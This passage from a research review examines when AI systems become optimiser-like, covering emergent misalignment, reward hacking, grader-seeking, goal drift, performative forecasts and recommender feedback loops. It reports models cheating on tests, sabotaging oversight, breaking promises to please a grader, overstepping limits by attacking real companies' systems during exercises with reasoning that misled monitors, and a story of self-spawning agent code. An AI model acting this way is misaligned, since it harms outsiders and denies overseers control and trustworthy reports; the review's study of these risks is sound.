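Minimax-regret training looks at the worst case instead. Regret is the best possible score in a maze minus the score the policy actually gets, and the aim is to find the policy π that achieves

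min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)],

where θ is a maze, V* is the best possible score and V is the policy's expected score. An automated adversary keeps choosing the mazes with the highest regret for the network to practise in. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret in those mazes is close to 1 however rare they are, so the adversary selects more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average score on any mixture of the mazes available to the adversary.

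They tested this in three types of maze. The proportion of mazes that distinguished the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training succeeded only if about 10 per cent of mazes distinguished the goals, while every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1 per cent. The strongest method also edited mazes to create similar ones, and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was highly robust in all three types of maze, even when only 1 in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

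The best possible score can be calculated exactly in a toy maze but rarely elsewhere. A more practical estimate of regret uses the best score the network has achieved so far, but this failed badly in one of the three mazes, where the mouse earned points by opening chests with keys. Most training mazes had plenty of chests, so a mouse that just collected keys did well. In the rare mazes with many keys and few chests, the network hardly ever got a high score by chance, so the estimate understated its regret. Combined with maze editing, this estimate led to worse results than ordinary training.

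An important advantage of this method is that a grid operator wouldn't have to guess in advance that the network might favour the north. But the simulator must be able to put large new loads in the south, and the reward must be right when it does. An adversary that only replays mazes from the training distribution can't find a case that never occurs there. When the original distribution contained no such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues succeeded only if the edits could create them.

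Shah and colleagues suggest handling situations that no simulator produces by keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever their outputs differ. In the example with two switches, the outputs of a network with goal A and one with goal B would differ as soon as the southern line became the busier one, and an operator could decide. But such a system may ask for help too often to be practical, and it would offer no protection if training had given every model goal B.

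Another option is to inspect the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that is a readable decision tree, trained in a small world where the goal was always in the same corner. It was clear from the tree that the policy had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. Engineers can't yet read a large neural network that easily, and even in CoinRun, the critic's value estimates were a poor guide to where the actor went.

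## What does narrow training on high-stakes material do to language models?

Engineers who want a language model for a specialised job usually take a general model and train it further on examples of that job, which is called fine-tuning. Even when the examples all concern one subject, such as software or medicine, the extra training can change how the model behaves on other subjects. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore a good way to find out how intensive training in one domain affects a model's behaviour outside it.

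### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that two control datasets did not produce it. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the model still learns to write vulnerable code, so the vulnerabilities alone evidently don't cause the change. What the code implies about its writer seems to matter.

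### Bad advice in fields where mistakes are costly

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately.

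Each model answered 44 questions, and another model graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong advice produced substantial misalignment, more than insecure code did, and no set of correct advice produced any. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

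Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on absurd answers often gave absurd answers themselves, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

About ten of the 44 questions concern health, so part of the score of a model trained on bad health advice comes from questions similar to its training material. How close a question is to that material does affect the answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong career advice, it gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data. It also gave some, less often, to questions about its worldview or everyday relationships.

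Small models can show the effect strongly. Turner and colleagues trained models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. They found that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time.

But the training data in these experiments was entirely wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones, 25 per cent wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment for health advice, while insecure code needed 75 per cent to cause even a mild effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on Turner and colleagues' three kinds of advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent. Both the models and the filler material differed from Wang and colleagues',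 so it is hard to say which explains the weaker effect. A company that fine-tunes a medical model on mostly sound advice, plus some ordinary conversation, probably faces a much lower risk of misalignment than the 40 per cent figure suggests.

### A character the model already knew

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about brakes can make it recommend bank robbery. The explanation in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", can't be the whole one. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

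The leading explanation builds on the simulator view in section 5, which holds that a text predictor can play many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers rewards the model for predicting a character who would give them, and such a character would also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially treats an honest adviser as 10,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and a malicious adviser would give answers like those in the training data ten times as often as an honest one. Each example then multiplies the odds of a malicious adviser by ten. After four examples the two are equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 100 times as likely. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, an honest adviser would write it too, so the odds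 hardly change. Gradient descent shifts the model in the same direction without doing this calculation, because moving towards the malicious character lowers the loss.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They split the numbers in one of its middle layers into 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning. They then artificially increased and reduced the thousand most promising features and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

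The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The reward was a single number, with no examples of how a villain talks, yet the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had the persona before this training, because it could hardly have learned one from numerical rewards alone.

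In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

However, no single feature fully predicted how any of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in Wang and colleagues' tests. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

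The broad misalignment is easy to reverse. After 35 training steps of four secure code examples each, the misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. A developer could therefore suppress the broad misalignment without fully removing the narrow habit that caused it.

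### Malicious answers are not yet steering

LawZero, a research organisation whose proposals are covered in section 10, interprets results like these as signs of implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because each test consists of a question and a graded answer. In these tests, a model that recommends robbing a bank does not go on to persuade a reluctant user or offer a second plan when the first fails. Flint's definition requires a return to the same outcome after a disturbance, and the tests provide no evidence of that. Only about five of the 44 questions concern power, and a model that says it would like to rule the world may be playing a stock villain without pursuing any goal.

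GPT-4o was not a pure predictor, because its developers had trained it to act as an assistant, although in these tests it had no tools and no task longer than one answer. The results probably carry over to a model trained only to predict text, since the characters it can simulate come from the text it learns from. If engineers fine-tuned such a model on the logs of grid operators who cut corners, it might simulate a careless operator in other matters too. A load forecaster trained only on numbers has no such characters to strengthen.

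### Learning to game the score

Outcome-based training can produce misbehaviour that nobody put in the data. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The grid network in section 3 does this when it disconnects districts because the simulator doesn't count them as blacked out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, many of them reward hacking. In one, an algorithm playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. Such accounts are chosen for being surprising, so they show what can happen but not how often.

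A model that learns to cheat on one task can also behave worse on others. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real programming tasks. These models scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive, made more things up and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active, which the main test would have missed because it was based on the models' answers.

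In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack also changes a model's behaviour outside the training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as evidence that training on overt cheating increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Trainers can partly remedy this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that the cheating is allowed. The method resembles the educational control for insecure code. In both cases, the outputs stay the same, but the context makes them weaker evidence that whoever produced them breaks rules.

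### Following the grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. This is the goal-environment ambiguity from section 7, with the grader's approval as the rival goal. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

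In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training documents instead of simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

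Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability by reinforcement learning, with no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
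| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The model already broke promises at a rate close to 87 per cent before it was trained on any of the documents.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether further training just makes a model more responsive to whatever it has read. They ran 14 programming evaluations with documents about trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, but its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints come from one training run.

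Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before and after training it to reward hack. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after.

This is closer to optimiser-like behaviour than anything in the experiments on bad advice. It resembles the test by Kenton and colleagues in section 2, in which experimenters move the cheese to see whether the mouse follows. Here, when what earned reward changed, the late checkpoint changed its behaviour to match, even when that meant breaking a promise. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking covers both.

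It is also unclear what such a model would do without a grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing would then tie its behaviour to what its developers intend. The remedy in section 7, adding training cases that separate the two goals, would also work less well, because a model that tracks the grader could get those cases right by learning what the grader rewards in them.

These checkpoints had been trained as agents, by practising programming tasks for reward. As we would expect from van der Weij and colleagues' framework (section 3), they are a good guide to what outcome-based training can do to a system that already understands what a grader is. They are poor evidence about how such training would affect a forecaster, because a forecaster gains nothing by modelling its grader.

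### A drift that resembles maximisation

The most direct test of whether language models become runaway optimisers comes from Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four simple control tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers. The tasks were:

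- harvesting a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left;
- keeping one level near a target while random changes push it up and down;
- keeping two independent levels near their targets;
- dividing ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two levels, or two stocks, they often did well for tens of steps and then began to increase one without limit, sometimes neglecting the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by about five units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then the level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. The simulation gave one point for each unit consumed but deducted ten for each unit above the target, so at the end the model was gaining 325 points per step and losing about 110,000.

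Neither model showed this runaway behaviour on the harvesting task. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested somewhat too much for the resource to regrow well. GPT-4o mini let the resource reach its maximum, then took too little and settled into a repeating cycle of two, three and four units.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give no overall failure rates in their forum post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures began at different steps and could affect either level. Some trials went well to the end, and the published tables show selected failures, so we know what the drift looks like but not how common it is.

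Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisers, and consider several explanations. Training may have given the models a default preference for more, or it may have combined separate objectives by adding them up, which makes it acceptable to neglect one. The models may also be imitating themselves, where a model continues the pattern of its own recent actions and stops following the instructions.

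The logs fit self-imitation best. In one of the stock trials, GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and was still choosing 0–10 at step 100. A text predictor would continue a sequence of numbers this way, but it is a very poor way to maximise reward. On the last step, the model earned about 0.9 points for harvesting and lost 489 for imbalance. Dividing the same thousand units so that the stocks ended up equal would have earned about 40 per cent more from harvesting alone.

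By Flint's definition, the most optimiser-like behaviour in the study was the models' success with a single level, where they kept returning to the target despite random disturbances. Deleting the history halfway through a failure could test whether the runaway behaviour also had a target. A model that was maximising something should carry on, while one that was copying its own earlier output should recover.

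*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a model's behaviour depends partly on the history it is given. Models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift. When the newer models were given the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and took over from there, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

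In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet's reasoning version usually switched. These models' goals depend partly on the record they are given, much as the simulated operator's goal in section 5 depends on the log. A grid controller built on a language model could likewise inherit an earlier controller's mistake.

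Both studies used models trained as general assistants, which a scaffold turned into agents by supplying the history and carrying out each action. The studies are therefore more relevant to non-agentic systems than the o3 results are. They show that a model can fail badly when it repeatedly takes its own outputs as input, even if the cause is ordinary prediction and the model has no goal of its own. In a high-stakes domain, such a failure could do as much damage as one caused by a goal.

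### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that required a model to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

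Anthropic had suggested in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic's researchers showed them the same evidence without the preceding context. When the researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

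The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was not permitted, the model went ahead much less often.

This is the clearest example in this section of optimiser-like behaviour outside familiar conditions. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and when one approach failed, Mythos 5 found another. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. In that situation, the models remained skilled and kept pursuing the task, but they often lost their caution about real harm.

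The models were still pursuing the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no other goals and no attempts to hide evidence. In some runs the models tried to stop. Anthropic describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning. That combination is enough to cause serious damage when a model's mistake about its surroundings harms outsiders. The bias can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Such a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake.

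Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This doesn't show that the disposition is rare, because few of those runs offered the same opportunity. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

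Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning runs, but the cause is still uncertain. The rate of biased reasoning did not increase over training, so Anthropic does not think the environments in those runs reward it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced it.

All of these models were already full agents before the exercises began, because their developers had trained them to complete long tasks with tools. The exercises then gave them a task and the power to act. The incidents are strong evidence that a trained agent can keep pursuing its task when its surroundings differ from what it was told, but almost no evidence that a load forecaster, which has no task to complete, would start to pursue one.

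## Can a system without goals steer the world through its surroundings?

A load forecaster has no task to complete, but people act on its forecasts, and their actions change the load. If engineers retrain the forecaster on the new load figures, or keep whichever version has been most accurate, its effects on the world help shape its successors. This loop can push the world in a particular direction even if no part of the loop has a goal.

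### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 2 per cent, few depositors worry, and the true probability is 2 per cent. If it publishes 60 per cent, enough of them consider withdrawing their money that the true probability is 60 per cent. Both forecasts are self-confirming, so both are correct.

They do not score equally well, however. A common measure of a forecast's error is log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a self-confirming forecast p, the expected loss is

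−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is about 0.10 nats at 2 per cent and 0.67 at 60 per cent. If the newspaper tries several forecasting models and keeps the one with the lowest loss, it will tend to keep one that says 2 per cent.

This outcome happens to be good for the depositors. But if the self-confirming forecasts were 2 and 99 per cent, the expected loss would be lower at 99 per cent (0.06), and the newspaper would tend to keep a model that causes bank runs. Selecting models for accuracy favours the more predictable outcome, even though nobody intended it to.

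The underlying problem is much older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast can exist despite these reactions if outcomes respond continuously to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts this history.

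Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property company Zillow, whose house-price predictions affect sale prices. Other predictions make themselves less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that traffic forecasts can do this, since drivers may avoid a road where they expect a jam.

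### Which kinds of training favour influence?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what a forecaster would publish if it took its own influence into account. Let f(p) be the true probability of a bank run once the forecast p is public. The slope of the expected log loss is then

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln((1 − p)/p).

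The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth and is zero when the forecast is self-confirming. The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the truth and is usually not zero at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly self-confirming.

In their bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-confirming. Their formula for f implies that a forecast of about 97 per cent has the lowest expected loss, and that this forecast makes the true probability of a run about 94 per cent. A forecaster that minimised its expected loss would therefore exaggerate the risk slightly and make a run very likely.

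Whether this second term affects a trained system depends on how engineers use the data:

- If they train the forecaster only on records from before anyone saw its forecasts, the outcomes cannot depend on p. Then f′(p) is zero in training and the term vanishes.
- If they publish the forecasts and repeatedly fit the model to what happened, each round of fitting still treats the outcomes as fixed. The term is missing, but the forecasts do affect the data.
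- If they compare whole models by their accuracy in deployment, the term returns, because each model's score includes the effects of its own forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that repeated fitting can lead the forecasts to settle on a self-confirming value that depends on where they started. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50 per cent drifts down to 10 per cent, and one of 70 per cent drifts up to 90 per cent. No part of this system prefers one outcome to another, yet if someone pushes the forecast from 10 to 30 per cent, retraining will bring both the forecast and the true risk back down. The loop of model, depositors and retraining is weakly optimiser-like by Flint's definition, like a ball in a valley.

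Comparing models in deployment favours those that make outcomes easier to predict, sometimes strongly. Perdomo describes an event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to one half than the forecast. A forecaster that stays near 50 per cent is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it calls 50 per cent likely happen about half the time. But its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while a forecast of 0 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must actively steer outcomes, which is what people who want a non-agentic forecaster are trying to avoid.

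### Can a better question or score help?

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, rewards honest forecasts as long as the forecasts don't affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that such rules do not stop experts from manipulating the world through their forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that prevents this. Oesterheld and colleagues found limits to this approach. For events with two outcomes, they can design a rule under which the best forecast is as close as they like to a self-confirming one, but the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts that accurate.

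Another option is to ask for conditional forecasts, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends. For instance, a load forecaster could estimate demand at each price the operator might charge. The operator's choice of price would then not make the forecast wrong, but nobody could check the estimates for prices the operator never charged.

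Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that influence is not the problem, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on its answer. What worries him is that something must choose between the self-confirming answers. He proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities determined by a rule laid down in advance. In simple cases, the set is an interval. One end is the probability if the forecaster gave no information, and the other is the self-confirming value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank had a 30 per cent chance of a run without any forecast, the answer would be 10 to 30 per cent. This leaves nothing to choose, but the answer is less precise, and it can miss self-confirming values elsewhere, such as 90 per cent. Heitzig offers a variant that includes them at the cost of a wider answer. (Section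 10 covers training that ignores a prediction's consequences.)

### Making users easier to predict

Recommender systems choose which articles, videos or products to show people, often by predicting what they will click on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that these systems can become more accurate either by predicting their users better or by changing who their users are and what they like. They call the incentive to change users hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist, and they tested which training methods reveal it.

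One test was a prediction task with two random targets that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for one target, the other became 0 at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but removed the error on the other target at the next.

In the other test, a system played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards were:

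| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, but always defecting yields −0.5 per step, while always cooperating yields 0. The training algorithm counted only the immediate reward, so the researchers expected the system to defect. If it cooperated, it was giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation.

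Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often failed, especially when the replacements were frequent. The measure of success stayed the same, but learners that had improved their own surroundings now scored better and got copied.

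Systems also failed when the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that rewarded total performance over several steps. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even with no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. A system that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its estimate for cooperating includes the benefit of the previous move. Engineers therefore cannot make a system ignore the future just by setting the weight on future rewards to zero.

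Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which learners constantly rotate through different copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next one. Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and very frequent replacement.

It did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. Showing simulated users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. The researchers built these user responses into the simulation, so it provides no evidence about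 how strongly real news services change their readers. It does show that changing the training method can make users' interests change more, even when the recommender's stated aim stays the same.

Engineers can create the same selection by hand. Suppose a grid operator tests several load forecasters in different regions and each month replaces the least accurate with a copy of the most accurate. One of them always forecasts a high evening peak, which leads the operator to raise evening prices. If the higher prices make demand flatter and easier to predict, that forecaster may become the most accurate and spread to every region, and the operator would have selected a pricing policy without intending to.

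### Does a news feed steer the future?

In 2021, Paul Christiano and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether systems like this are dangerous on a large scale. Christiano had described a slow catastrophe in which powerful optimisation for easily measured goals gradually replaces human reasoning in shaping society. Ngo first read this as a claim about narrow, non-agentic AI, and doubted that it could do so much harm. Some of Christiano's examples involved extortion or police forces hiding their failures. Ngo asked how anyone could train a narrow system on whether one kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later. He argued that a system able to plan for that would be general enough to learn subtler goals than the easily measured ones.

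Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit the claim to non-agentic systems. The systems he had in mind understand the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. He agreed that non-agentic reasoning is not a concern if "agentic" covers everything that steers the future. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as steering.

Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed weakly steers the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought that it does so only in the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. To count as steering, the feed would have to choose posts *because* they would increase polarisation in the long run. He thought that any polarisation came from an accidental link between what people click on today and what they believe later, so a feed that became better at getting clicks would not necessarily become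 better at polarising people.

This distinction is useful and close to Flint's. If a new law or a change in public mood weakened the link between clicks and polarisation, a feed that optimised only for clicks would do nothing to restore it. But a side effect can still be very harmful, so the distinction matters more for predicting how the harm will grow than for deciding whether to worry about it.

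Christiano thought that A/B testing comes much closer to steering. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the one with better results. If it measures clicks within the hour, it selects for clicks. If it compared whole communities and measured their use of the product a year later, it would select for whatever had changed their habits by then, even if nobody understood how. It would need to compare communities because assigning each user separately misses effects that spread from person to person. Neither version of the product needs a goal, because the selection happens in the company's testing process, as it does in population-based training.

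Competition between organisations could work in a similar way. Christiano argued that measurable goals are easier to pursue, so organisations that pursue them tend to succeed and control a growing share of resources. Ngo answered that organisations suffer when they pursue crude metrics. For example, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. He also thought most large institutions are under too little pressure to optimise anything very hard.

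### From short training to long plans

No company can wait 30 years for the result of an A/B test, so Christiano accepted that selection by such tests can steer the very long-term future only if systems apply what they learn over short periods to much longer ones. He saw many plausible ways for a model to extend its behaviour from 100 days to 10,000. Engineers could also train a model to predict what its own judgement will be a minute later, which links many short steps into a long one.

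Ngo thought that this could just as easily produce good behaviour. He pointed out that people given a task in a new field quickly learn sophisticated concepts and can then aim for more than what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that the issue is a system's motivation, not which concepts it can learn. There are many ways to extend a goal over a longer period without improving it. On this view, a recommender trained to increase use over a week might come to aim for use over a decade, but it is less clear why it would come to aim for its users' well-being.

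Both thought some generalisation to longer periods was plausible, and Christiano called its extent a wide-open empirical question. Anthropic's runs in section 8 involved trained agents, not recommenders, and the longest covered only a tiny fraction of 10,000 days.

### Steering or imitation?

The same question applies to language models over much shorter periods. A system is *consequence-blind* if it ignores how its outputs will affect its later inputs. Ordinary training on text seems likely to produce such a system. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this training shapes a model's early computations to help it predict later words as well as the next one. But the training text is fixed in advance, so the model can prepare for later words but can't change them.

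That stops being true when engineers train a model on complete answers it has written itself. In 2022, Murphy and Megan looked for signs of steering in four such models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series and in the GPT-3 models they were based on. They gave the models more than 1,000 prompts, each asking for a random choice between a toxic statement and a helpful one, labelled A and B. The letters are harmless, so if a model chose the toxic statement's letter less often, the text it would have to write next might be affecting its choice.

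Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly avoided the toxic option, and none of the base models did. But Murphy and Megan realised that a model could have learned to avoid any letter that appears next to offensive text, without anticipating anything. Most of the InstructGPT models had also learned by copying human demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and copying polite answers could produce the same preference.

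Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is also hard to apply to language models, because it tests learning algorithms rather than finished models. If researchers explain the game in a prompt, a model may cooperate because the people in its training text do. Training the model inside the game on immediate reward alone would be more informative, since that should teach it to defect. A capable model might still recognise the test, especially if its training data included the paper. Tests in very unfamiliar settings, such as an invented language, could make imitation less likely. The main difficulty, as with the simulated operators in section 5, is distinguishing the model's own tendencies from those of a character it is predicting.

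A model's outputs can also return to it during use, without retraining. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that writes tweets to increase engagement and can retrieve its earlier tweets before writing more. They found that such loops can lead a model to optimise an objective while causing harmful side effects. The weights stay fixed, so the optimisation takes place in the text that passes around the loop.

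### When the best answer is an agent

The 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes this idea to an extreme. Its main character has built a text predictor tuned to give good answers, with no memory, no wants and no way to act. It suggests buying paperclips online when asked for the best way to get a lot of them by tomorrow. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

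The model can write this without a hidden motive, as long as it recognises that language models can write useful code and that trying many ideas may work better than trying one. The story's conclusion is that the danger comes from optimality itself, meaning the search for very good answers, and that agents are just an effective tool that such answers may include. Even the first short program is an agent, since it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it.

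In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, so nothing happens. In the author's alternative version, where the program runs, the code might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. But one copy of the model might also identify the poor coordination between copies and write a better version of the program. Further improvements could produce a large, organised system of programs, all devoted to paperclips. The optimisation would happen around the model, which would be no more intelligent than before.

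Most of these steps depend on a single human decision:

1. The model writes the program. At this point it is only text.
2. A person runs it. This is the last step that needs anyone's approval.
3. The program runs whatever the model writes next, with no further check.
4. Some of that new code improves the program itself. This also requires the model to write code that works.

The last step is the most speculative, because errors build up in long chains of code. The author replies that only one branch has to survive. As a rough calculation, suppose every working program starts five more. If each new one works 10 per cent of the time, the number of working programs halves with every generation and the process soon dies out. If each works 40 per cent of the time, the number doubles. A moderate improvement in the model's reliability could therefore turn a process that dies out harmlessly into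 one that grows rapidly.

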